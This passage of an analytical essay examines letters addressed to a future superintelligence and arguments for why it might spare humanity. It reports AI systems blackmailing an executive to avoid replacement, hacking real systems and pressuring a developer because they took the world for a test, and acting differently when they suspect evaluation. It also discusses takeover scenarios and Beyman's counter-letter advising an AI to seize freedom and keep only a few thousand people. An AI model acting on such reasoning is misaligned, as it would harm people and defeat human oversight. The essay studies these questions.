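Another response was that the letters address the wrong reader. One commenter asked whether we should beg the people trying to build such an AI to stop, instead of begging an unbuilt AI to spare us. Shepherd made the same point to proto.life, saying that people need persuading now so that humanity never has to bargain with an AI.

Two other comments illustrate why bargaining may come too late. One was only the title of a short story, "I Made You" by Walter M. Miller Jr., in which an autonomous war machine on the Moon kills a man who helped make it, despite his pleas. The other repeated a remark from Facebook that there is no point arguing with a steel rolling machine once it has grabbed your arm. Unlike the rolling machine, a superintelligence would understand the argument, but it may not be persuaded. People who build AI are much more promising readers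 because they can understand the argument and also want to live.

Turchin agrees about the order of priorities. A commenter on his message thought the field was sinking from confidence that engineers would make AI friendly, to offering philosophical reasons for AI to be friendly, to simply asking it to be. Turchin replied that plenty of people were still working on other kinds of AI safety and that his approach was only the last line of defence. The objection is therefore weak when people write letters in addition to doing other things. It would be stronger if letters took time the writers could have spent persuading developers, or if they gave readers the impression that the AI was coming whatever anyone did.

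### Beyman's case against preserving humanity

Alex Beyman's counter-letter is the most thorough response to the *Appeal*. He goes through its arguments almost one by one and would have the AI keep only a few thousand people. He also advises the AI on how to win its freedom, although he says he hopes it will be merciful.

Beyman calls the trap and simulation passages "religion, targeted at AI" because of how they are meant to work. He thinks religions spread partly by fixing people's values in place with rewards and punishments that nobody can check. The *Appeal* likewise tells the AI that an unseen power may be watching, and that good behaviour may bring kind treatment and bad behaviour ruin. The AI can't test any of this before it has to choose. Beyman sees the passages as part of a wider attempt by researchers to give AI values that no argument can change.

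He also thinks these passages teach the AI something about their authors. They would obviously benefit if the AI believed it might be in a simulation, and he concludes that humans put their own interests ahead of the truth. He exaggerates, because people can sincerely believe something that also suits them, and the authors say openly that they are pleading for their lives. But the suspicion could seriously weaken the rest of the letter. Elsewhere the authors ask the AI to negotiate with people and give them time to become useful, and an AI that thought humans were manipulative would trust their offers less.

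Whether the AI should take the risk, as Beyman advises, depends on how bad giving in would be. Suppose that freedom is worth 1 to the AI and destruction 0, that *c* is the value of giving in, and that *q* is the chance that the threat is real. Acting is the better choice whenever

1 − *q* > *c*.

Beyman says that serving humans would be worse than death, and compares it to a person having to grow bananas for chimpanzees forever. That puts *c* below zero, so the AI should act however likely the threat is. Turchin asks for only a millionth of the AI's resources, which would make *c* 0.999999, so the AI should hold back if the chance of punishment is more than one in a million. They therefore disagree mainly about how much the AI has to give up. Both could be right, Beyman about an AI that people kept as a servant and Turchin about one that merely left them alone.

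Beyman doesn't believe the AI could safely leave people alone. He expects humans to resent losing their position and never stop plotting to get it back. He thinks they could build rival AIs and would have an advantage in a long war on Earth, because making robots requires dozens of materials and long supply chains, while people need only clean water, shelter and food. All this would lower *c*, since an AI that spared everyone would have to keep defending itself.

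Beyman's own plan makes the danger look smaller. The AI would first establish itself in the asteroid belt, and Beyman says that once it could mine and build there, it could ignore humanity for some decades. With that lead, it could presumably use the time to make itself even safer. It would have reason to watch people and stop them from building a rival, but that alone isn't a reason to kill them.

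Beyman's best point is that many of the questions in the *Appeal* can just as easily be turned against humans. Perhaps humans are in a simulation run by an AI that wants to see whether they will enslave machines. Perhaps the aliens are machines too and would be angry at how people had treated the AI. The *Appeal* assumes that any powerful observer would side with humans, and it gives the AI little reason to agree. Even so, the reversed questions mostly give people a reason to treat AIs well. An observer who disapproves of enslaving AIs wouldn't necessarily approve of a freed AI killing everyone on the planet.

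The few people who replied wrote more about whether Beyman's text should exist than about its contents. One reader, who had downvoted it, asked whether the site should allow it, but also wondered whether it might do some good by convincing more people that they were in danger. Another reader answered that a ban would sacrifice open discussion and gain nothing, since a superintelligence could take the ban into account and work out what Beyman would have written. The first reader withdrew the downvote but didn't upvote the text.

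The argument against a ban also applies to the letters that plead for humanity. If a superintelligence can reconstruct Beyman's text without reading it, it can reconstruct Turchin's as well. If weaker systems learn from what people publish, Turchin's text might help and Beyman's might hurt, and the reader was right to be uneasy. Anyone who thinks the friendly letters matter but the hostile one is harmless needs some reason to expect machines to learn only from the friendly ones.

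Turchin endorsed the *Appeal* but disowned Beyman's letter. In response, a commenter compared him to Moses, who told the Israelites not to add to God's word, and noted that Christianity, Islam and Mormonism had followed anyway.

### What readers made of the simulation passages

Readers generally took the simulation passages more seriously than the stranger parts of the letters. One commenter on the *Appeal* called some of its arguments laughable, citing aliens and other branches of the multiverse. Another thought we probably are in a simulation, because interesting times are more likely to be simulated, and wanted people to work on breaking out of it. A comment signed "AIDAN" and written in the voice of a group of AIs listed the arguments it acknowledged, which included simulation, option value, markets and the trap but not aliens.

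The passages also drew some of the most specific criticism. One reader asked why the passages mentioned Roko's basilisk, which many people consider dangerous to discuss, when there were less risky examples of acausal trade. Another pointed out that if such letters can influence an AI, telling it that it may be in a simulation could make it more deceptive. It might behave well only while it thought someone was testing it.

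One of Turchin's readers couldn't see why anyone running a test of benevolence would leave hints that it was a test. The reader argued that an AI might then learn to be good only when it noticed hints, and would be dangerous in the real world, where there are none. Another reader's first instinct was that a bored programmer would leave some in as a joke, but they couldn't think of a rational reason to do it. Turchin answered that Nelson's promise creates doubt without any hints. In his version 0.79, he gave a separate section to another objection, by Donald Hobson.

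Holler's simpler objection, in proto.life, was that if the AI knew people were only code, it would have no compelling reason not to destroy them. But Turchin relies on the AI's fear for itself. In a simulation the AI is also only code, so whoever runs the simulation can switch it off. Holler's objection would be a good reply to an argument based on the moral importance of simulated people.

The best defence of the simulation argument came from a reader of Beyman's letter, who granted that it was religion but asked whether it was true. The reader wrote that an AI grows up in simulations, so it should assume by default that it is still in training. A richer and more detailed world would not prove that training had ended, since the AI's world might have become richer several times before. Unlike the passage in the *Appeal*, this version doesn't depend on future historians or video games, only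 on the AI knowing how its own developers work.

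## Would doubt about reality make an AI spare humans?

Donald Hobson's objection to Turchin's message applies to every letter that relies on simulation. An AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones, so its choices matter only if it is in base reality. It should therefore act as if it were there, even if it thinks that unlikely.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of paperclips if it kills everyone and 99 if it spares them. This 1% sacrifice is much bigger than the millionth Turchin asks for, but it keeps the sums simple. If the AI is in a test, the testers switch it off for killing people and otherwise let it keep making simulated paperclips.

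| | The world is real | Test, for an AI that counts simulated paperclips | Test, for an AI that counts only real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare everyone | 99 | 99 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is in a test. For an AI that counts simulated paperclips, killing is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average and sparing is worth 99, so it should spare people if *p* is above 1 per cent. For an AI that counts only real ones, killing is worth 100(1 − *p*) and sparing is worth 99(1 − *p*), so killing is the better choice unless the AI is certain that it's in a test. Raising *p* from 1 per cent to 99 per cent shrinks both figures in the same proportion, so the decision doesn't change.

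Nobody knows which column a future AI would belong in. An AI that valued every simulated paperclip could fill its computers with them and would have less use for our atoms, so the dangerous AI the letters are written for probably doesn't value them all. It might still value paperclips in whatever world it finds itself in, and would then belong in the middle column. Hobson's objection is also weaker against an AI that wants to survive, because a shutdown inside a simulation is as final as any other.

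### Watchers and release

One reply to Hobson is that the AI could lose or gain something in the real world, such as the goodwill of the alien or secret AIs that Turchin thinks may be watching. Fear of such a watcher would affect both AIs in the table, but it has nothing to do with simulation. A watcher that cared about people and could defeat the AI would also have good reason to step in before anyone died. If nothing has interfered by the time the AI is able to kill everyone, the AI has some evidence that no such watcher exists.

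Another answer is to let an AI that passes the test into the real world. In James Miller's 2012 version, the maker of a lesser AI releases it if it turns out to be friendly. Passing the test would then be the AI's only way to make real paperclips, and the zero in the bottom right of the table would become the number it expected to make after its release.

However, sensible testers wouldn't release a paperclip maximizer if they could see its goal. If they couldn't, it would behave well only until it was sure it had been released. Turchin's nested test worlds would make it wait longer, but its confidence that it was out would probably grow as it spread through space and nobody intervened.

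### Matolcsi's ten planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes rewarding the AI instead. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across much of the universe, he wants people to use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would have to fool an AI that was only just clever enough to take over. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, he would use physical planets under a sky of fake stars.

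An AI that takes over one of these worlds passes if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, provided it doesn't torture anyone there. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

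An AI that wants only real paperclips now has a reason to pass the test, because sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it is in the test. It must also rewrite its code to commit itself to leaving the Earth alone before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. It can then conquer the rest of the universe, but the commitment holds even if it later concludes that its world was real.

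Matolcsi had already come across a version of Hobson's reasoning about people, which says that they should assume their universe is real because they could achieve far more in a real one than in a simulated one. He calls this the exact inverse of Pascal's wager, because a creator almost certainly exists but the stakes are higher if he doesn't. He replies that the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that a tiny part of it is worth more than everything here. He suggests giving some of the simulated worlds a small universe, so that the AIs in them will suspect that the simulators' universe is much larger.

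Ten planets is a made-up number, as he says, and the payment would depend on how likely humanity was to succeed. Let *h* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a civilization like ours builds a safe superintelligence and keeps the promise. Let *T* be the total number of planets it would then pay to all the simulated copies. A policy of sparing people gains *hT* planets on average and loses 1 − *h*, so it is worthwhile if

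*T* > (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*.

If *h* were one in a million, *T* would have to be about a million planets, or ten for each of 100,000 copies. Our galaxy alone probably has more than 100 billion planets, so a civilization that owned many galaxies could easily provide that many.

The offer is hardly a threat, unlike Turchin's version of Nelson's promise. Matolcsi wants every AI he simulates to end up glad it existed, partly for moral reasons and partly because a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats. He would ask more of an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. If it handed over power to a new AI with human values, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only spared people, it would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most a 25 per cent chance.

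### Would anyone pay?

Several commenters doubted that people would keep such a promise once they were safe. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money it ever earns on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of that money on them. Another commenter noted that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either, and that it would still want the deal if it thought there was a 50% chance they would. A 50% chance only halves *h* in the formula.

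Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose earlier post Matolcsi was answering, thinks *h* could be astronomically small. He argues that someone who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance may not know how hard the problem is, and that the outcome may already be almost settled. In his example, which uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, we survive only if 75 quantum coin-tosses all land the right way. The branches where we fail would then outweigh the others by about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², to one. Even if the survivors offered all their matter in trade, they could hardly secure a single star for humans in the other branches.

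Matolcsi answered that the civilizations that trade for our survival don't have to have split from ours recently. A human civilization that diverged 200 years ago would do, as long as it had similar worries and made similar promises. Soares agreed that 75 coin-tosses would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, since chance affects which people are born. But he thought that such distant relatives would have a huge number of doomed worlds to rescue, and that other AIs would make rival offers. If anyone did trade for our survival, he expected it to be kind aliens.

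An AI might also need to be offered more than one planet to spare humans. If it avoided ruining the Earth, it might start expanding later, and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million in case aliens are expanding too, and thinks enough people would contribute to offer the AI ten times that much. That is far more than ten planets, but still a small share of what a successful civilization would own.

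He is less hopeful about the takeover itself. He would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but an AI racing to be first could win or lose a universe, so a few planets wouldn't stop it from using nuclear weapons. Even if the argument succeeds in preventing human extinction, it might not protect most people now alive.

### Tests without hints

Turchin includes possible hints of a simulation throughout his message, and one of his readers objected that a well-made test would contain none. This is a good objection to his list of coincidences, but an AI could doubt that its world is real without them. An AI that accepts Matolcsi's argument reasons from what civilizations are likely to build, and it would see a world without hints whether or not it was in a test.

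It already seems possible to make such a test for today's models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced systems. None of the models in the study could reliably tell records of the test sessions from records of real use.

However, a kind simulator might accidentally leave hints about whether a world is simulated. Matolcsi would never create an AI whose whole life was misery, so a miserable AI could infer that it wasn't in one of his simulations and was free to kill. He accepts this because he thinks it matters more not to create such an AI. An AI would learn little from seeing humans suffer if it couldn't check whether they were conscious, because Matolcsi would prefer to fill his simulations with unconscious characters or willing actors. Otherwise, he would give the people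 in them a happy afterlife.

### A rogue AI's own simulations

A rogue AI that defeated humanity could run simulations too, and use them to reassure its younger self. Turchin expects a friendly AI to win this contest by spending more. A commenter on Matolcsi's post worked out why the rogue might need to spend much less. Suppose humans had a chance *p* of winning and would run *s* simulations if they did. The rogue wants its younger self to put the chance of being in a human test at no more than *p*′. If *p* is small, it needs to run roughly

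*s* × *p* ÷ *p*′

simulations in which an AI that kills everyone carries on undisturbed. If humans had one chance in 1,000 and would run a million simulations, the rogue could bring its younger self's estimate down to 1 per cent with only 100,000. The less likely humans were to win, the fewer it needs.

This works well against a threat of shutdown, because the threat's force depends on how likely the AI thinks it is that humans are testing it. It works less well against an offer of payment. By Hobson's reasoning, an AI that values only real paperclips should ignore any simulation in which nothing real is at stake, including the rogue's. To compete, the rogue would have to pay its copies real planets too. Matolcsi thinks the rogue would struggle to outbid humanity, because some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up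 two to gain one.

Matolcsi is less sure about an AI that mainly wants to survive. After conquering the universe, it could simulate its own youth many times and give every copy a long life. It might prefer this to handing power to a successor with human values. He thinks it would still leave people alive on Earth, because this takes few resources and would help if the simulators turned out to be human.

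### What the simulators want

The possibility of being in a simulation restrains an AI only if it thinks the simulators care how it treats people. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward a paperclip maximizer for being "nice to the monkeys". The letters suggest several possible simulators who might not reward kindness to humans, including players of war games and a paperclip maximizer studying its future rivals.

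Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants have at least as much reason as any hostile AI to simulate this period, and that his own post is evidence of what some of them would want. He concedes that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it stopped paying attention to the human ones.

Simulators who don't care what the AI does are only a minor problem for the argument. They make a reward for good behaviour less likely, but a larger reward can make up for that. Simulators who would reward the AI for killing people are a more serious problem, because their offers cancel the human ones. It is hard to think of a common motive for such an offer, but an AI that is good at inventing hypotheses might find one.

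Human simulators might also be unwilling to give the AI what it wants. If its goal involved torturing people, for example, giving it ten planets would be an atrocity. Matolcsi would try to negotiate an acceptable substitute, but he admits that some AIs might refuse every offer and see no reason to cooperate.

### Models that suspect a test

Today's language models often have to judge whether their situation is real, because developers test them in invented ones. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested.

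The clearest sign that doubt about reality can restrain a model comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it decided it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else might explain part of the difference.

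O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that several companies have shown that advanced models can tell tests from real use very reliably, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found models changing their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognized a test. The company also thought the models might be recognizing tests more often than researchers realized.

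A model could suspect that any situation might be a test without being able to tell which ones are. The letters try to produce something close to this state of mind. It would hinder researchers, who couldn't see how the model would behave if it felt unobserved. Monitoring models in real use is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests before release indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

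### Models that thought nothing was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from that year which suggest that belief in a simulation can also make a model more dangerous. In each case, testers gave a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

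The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. It often took signs of reality as proof that the simulation was elaborate.

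The researchers then replayed the session, adding stronger signs that the target was real at the point just before the model settled on its plan. This raised the share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, much the same as before. It stopped using that route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

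An unreleased research model was more careful but reached the same wrong conclusion. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into another company's system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It always backed off when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement said that the internet was simulated.

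An AI can do harm without doubting reality. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it had reached a real company's website but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In replays, more evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the site from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

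Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model thought the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole setting as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, so the percentages may overstate how often they would do real harm.

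UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 failed to extract protected information from a simulated network, then submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's conclusion that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the model apparently mistook the developers for part of the test. UK AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident and said the configurations it had tested were not on sale.

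In October, the institute published replays in which it edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. When it was wrong about the target, it always made the convenient mistake of taking a real person for a simulated one. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports separate replays by Anthropic in which Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

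A plain statement of reality stopped Mythos 5 in one set of replays but not in the other, which may be partly due to where the statement appeared. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems were off limits stopped the model at once in 90 per cent of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. UK AISI put its correction in a summary of past work, where the model may have given it less weight.

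### Being graded and being in a game

Suspecting that it is in a simulated test can restrain an AI if it thinks it is being graded, because misbehaviour may have consequences for it. But the suspicion can also remove one reason for restraint if the AI concludes that nothing around it is real, since misbehaviour would then seem to have no victims.

The models in the hacking exercises also knew they were being graded, but they thought the grade was for finding hidden information. In the blackmail study, a model that suspected a test could guess that the testers were looking for misconduct. So believing in graders seems to help only when the model also believes the graders want restraint. This is a small-scale example of the objection about simulators' aims, with real models and human testers.

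Anthropic trains its models on many tasks set in imitation websites and programs, and thinks they may have learned as a result to assume that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, much as one of Beyman's readers recommended. In one task, Mythos 5 recognized that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but the habit is dangerous in a system that can't reliably tell a sandbox from the real world.

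The letters differ in which of the two thoughts they encourage. Turchin says repeatedly that the testers care how the AI treats people, whereas the passage about video games in the *Appeal* only makes the AI's world seem imaginary. Judging by the 2026 incidents, that passage could do more harm than good. A message that asked the AI to treat people as real, whatever it believed about its world, would avoid the problem, but the message would have to give a paperclip maximizer some other reason to comply.

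### From current models to a superintelligence

None of these studies tests the letters' main argument. The models were trying to finish a task, and they seem to have accepted whatever view of reality let them continue. They weren't paperclip maximizers weighing the use of human atoms against the risk of a shutdown, and they weren't offered planets in exchange for sparing humans. The incidents show that belief in a simulation doesn't automatically make an AI careful, but they can't show how an AI would act after working through Turchin's or Matolcsi's calculation and accepting it.

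A superintelligence might also be better at judging evidence. That could make the letters less persuasive, because an AI that correctly concluded that its world was real would have nothing to fear from testers. The trend among current models is unclear. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 reasoned towards convenient conclusions more often than less capable Claude models, but Anthropic found less of this in the later and more capable Mythos 5.1.

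The evidence is more relevant to a Young AI, which might be built with similar methods and have similar habits. Those habits can change with training. When Anthropic's researchers gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more practice at tasks that reward respecting limits, it averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Whether a Young AI responds to doubt about reality with caution or recklessness may therefore depend more on its training than on how likely it thinks a simulation is.

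## Option value and information: what an AI would have reason to keep

According to the letters' option-value argument, an AI may have a reason not to kill everyone yet, even if it is certain that its world is real and that nobody is watching. It can't undo extinction, it will know much more later, and waiting takes few resources. If it keeps humans, it may find a use for them, and it can still kill them if it doesn't.

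Turchin asks the AI to put off irreversible acts until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe. He also uses irreversibility to answer the objection that any Pascal's wager can be reversed to support the opposite choice. He says that sparing people and killing them are not symmetrical choices, because only an AI that spares them can change its mind later.

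### When waiting is better

Suppose an AI can kill humans now or wait one period and then decide. It sees a 10 per cent chance that humans will be worth 60 units of paperclips to it and a 90 per cent chance that they will be worth nothing. Killing them would gain it 10 units. Waiting would lose it 1 unit, but it would then know whether they are useful.

If it had to decide once and for all, it should kill them, since 10 per cent of 60 is only 6. But if it waits, it can keep them if they are useful and otherwise collect its 10 units late. Waiting is therefore worth

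0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 14.

The result changes if the AI becomes surer that humans are useless, or if delay becomes more expensive:

| Chance that humans prove useful | Loss from waiting | Value of killing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 9 |

In general, let *p* be the chance that humans prove useful, *V* their value if they do, *G* the gain from killing them and *d* the loss from waiting. Waiting is better if

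*p*(*V* − *G*) > *d*.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If useful humans would add one part in a million to everything the AI achieved, after subtracting the value of their atoms, then the AI should wait as long as it thinks the chance of their being useful is above one in 1,000.

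Greenblatt also describes cases in which such a small incentive would fail. An impatient AI might lose more than one part in a million from a month's delay, so in the example above it would not be justified in waiting even if it were certain that humans were useful. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to saving people, much as human organizations rarely pursue tiny aims unrelated to their main work.

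Waiting can also be dangerous for the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking those people apart may be easier than protecting all the AI's possessions from the new one. Sparing humanity would require the AI at least to watch people closely, although Turchin describes it as merely taking no action. Defeat by a rival could be as final for the AI as extinction for us, so his asymmetry holds only if the AI can prevent that defeat without killing everyone.

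### The squiggle maximizer's reply

In 2023 a commenter replied to the *Appeal* as a "squiggle maximizer", another name for a paperclip maximizer. The commenter agreed that such an AI would probably keep humans in some form at first, because this would take comparatively few resources. But the AI's top priority would be to work out its strategy, and it would eventually be able to think of everything. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," the commenter wrote, unless humans really would be good for squiggles in the long run.

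In the two-period example, waiting is clearly the AI's best choice, yet in nine cases out of ten it learns that humans are useless and kills them in the second period. The option-value argument can give an AI a reason to delay killing people, but whether they survive after that depends on whether it finds an actual use for them.

The reply doesn't show that the AI would be wrong to wait. An AI that gives humans a 10 per cent chance of being useful must expect to find a use one time in ten. If it were sure that it would find none, its estimate should already be zero.

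It is unclear how long the delay would last. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying different kinds, then switch permanently to the best one. Humanity's delay could be much shorter than a million years, because the AI might work out what use humans are early in its research and wouldn't have to keep them until the rest was done.

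Turchin gives the AI a reason to postpone that question. Working out whether it is in a simulation, for example, might require modelling other AIs and much of the universe, which could take more computing power than the AI would gain from human atoms. It could spare people now and do the calculation once it controls a galaxy. Earth would then add very little to its resources, but a strict maximizer that had found no use for humans would still take it.

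### Killing people reversibly

Both main letters include a fallback. Turchin asks an AI that must kill us to freeze or scan our brains first, and the *Appeal* asks it to make sure it can bring us back. Turchin also suggests that an AI in need of material could "borrow" human atoms by uploading everyone's mind to a computer, then recreate the Earth when resources are easier to obtain.

These requests weaken the main argument, because an AI that can restore humanity has not made an irreversible choice. Suppose the AI in the example can store everyone's data for 0.1 units and restore people for 30 if it finds a use for them. Killing them now and keeping the data is worth

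10 − 0.1 + 0.1 × (60 − 30) = 12.9.

Waiting is still slightly better at 14, but only if the AI loses less than 2.1 units by waiting. If it loses more, this calculation favors killing everyone and keeping the data.

The *Appeal* asks the AI whether keeping people alive would take more resources than killing and then resurrecting them. But the AI would resurrect them only if it found a use for them, so it should count only a tenth of the 30 units for resurrection, or 3. The *Appeal* adds that its writers would trust the AI much less after a resurrection, which matters if the AI's plans for people depend on their cooperation.

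For a Young AI, killing may still be mostly irreversible. Neuroscientists surveyed by brain-preservation researchers gave a median estimate of 40 per cent for the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved this way. Scanning billions of brains might also be slow and expensive at first. However, one LessWrong reader thought that freezing the brains or preserving them in plastic would be very cheap compared with building homes in space.

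In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, an AI keeps only the data. In the passage that Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI expands around people for about three months, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". This is roughly what Turchin requests as a fallback, but the victims stay dead unless the AI later sees a reason to revive them.

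People also disagree about whether a scan would count as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without their consent as death, unless the person would accept it after thinking it over.

### What an AI could learn from humans

The letters also give the AI a more definite reason to keep people, which is that they are a source of knowledge it couldn't easily get elsewhere. Turchin says each person holds a lot of unique information that would take few resources to preserve and be almost impossible to reconstruct. A reader of the *Appeal* similarly told the AI that information created it, and that humans hold, produce and process information.

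An AI could value information without being curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains that such an AI could estimate how useful a piece of information might be and investigate whenever the likely benefit exceeded the effort. It could even set aside time to study oddities with no obvious use, because some had proved valuable before.

Turchin's most specific suggestion is that an AI could simulate human history to predict alien AIs. The AI knows of only one planet where evolution produced a species that built an AI, so it could simulate that planet's history many times with small changes and see what people built. Knowing more about people would make the simulations more accurate.

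Another LessWrong commenter thought that many kinds of superintelligence would study their origins for this reason, even one that wanted only gold atoms, but didn't claim that 99 per cent of the superintelligences people were likely to build would do so. The information would matter more to an AI that expected to meet aliens. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that a belief in fast-expanding, competitive alien civilizations might lead an AI not to destroy humanity immediately.

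Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that humans would be worth studying. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI that wanted interesting minds could build far more interesting ones out of the same matter. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes the AI will find us charming, but a weaker one to Turchin, because a mind the AI had designed itself would tell it little about what evolution produces on other planets.

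Their other, more damaging objection is that an AI that cared about its history might preserve human brains "in amber" or make a digital record of how our atoms used to be arranged. For Turchin's purpose, such a record might be better than living people. The AI would want to know what humans were like when they built it, and after a century under its rule, their descendants would no longer be typical of a species about to build an AI.

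### How many people an AI would need

An AI that wants living humans may still need very few of them. Beyman pointed out that a few thousand three-toed sloths would be enough to conserve the species, so nobody has to support a billion. Many kinds of research also need relatively few people. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and studying the other eight billion people would add almost nothing.

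An AI can take a good sample only if it knows roughly what it is looking for. Turchin argues that nobody knows in advance which information will be critical, so the AI should keep all of it rather than a sample. The quagga, a kind of zebra, illustrates his point. It died out in the 1880s, and a century later researchers recovered some of its DNA from a dried skin in a museum. Nobody could have recorded that DNA sequence when the animal was alive. Keeping a skin was enough to preserve it, but did not save the quagga from extinction.

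The argument for keeping everyone alive is therefore strongest while the AI can't copy what people know, because each person who dies takes some information with them. This is why Turchin also wants the AI to look for cures for ageing. Once the AI can make good scans of people, it can keep the information without keeping them. The main argument that would still apply is Chakrabarti's, that only a very large population produces a few truly original thinkers.

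Turchin calls preserving the whole Earth the "costliest strategy" for an AI in its early stages, far more demanding than maintaining a habitat for a small group or storing a few milligrams of data. He estimates that the stored data would run to exabytes. One exabyte shared among eight billion people is 125 megabytes each, far too little for a detailed brain scan, so keeping a copy of everyone's mind would take much more. Greenblatt ranks the options in the same order. He thinks keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, keeping them physically alive would take more, and avoiding catastrophic damage to the Earth would take even more, though probably less than a billionth.

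All these shares are tiny, but an AI that wants only information has no reason to preserve a planet if it can get the same information from a database. Beyman adds that the resources needed to keep everyone would grow if people were free to have children and settle other worlds. At 1 per cent growth a year, eight billion people would become 80 trillion in a little over 900 years. A habitat of fixed size avoids this growth, but only by limiting how many children people can have.

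The If Anyone Builds It essay *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* uses horses as a precedent for keeping only a small part of a population. After cars arrived, the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, even though horses were still useful for sport and some farm work. A similar fall in the human population would mean more than six billion deaths. The horses that survived were either still useful or owned by people who loved them. According to the essay, a superintelligence would have no use for us and probably no love for us either.

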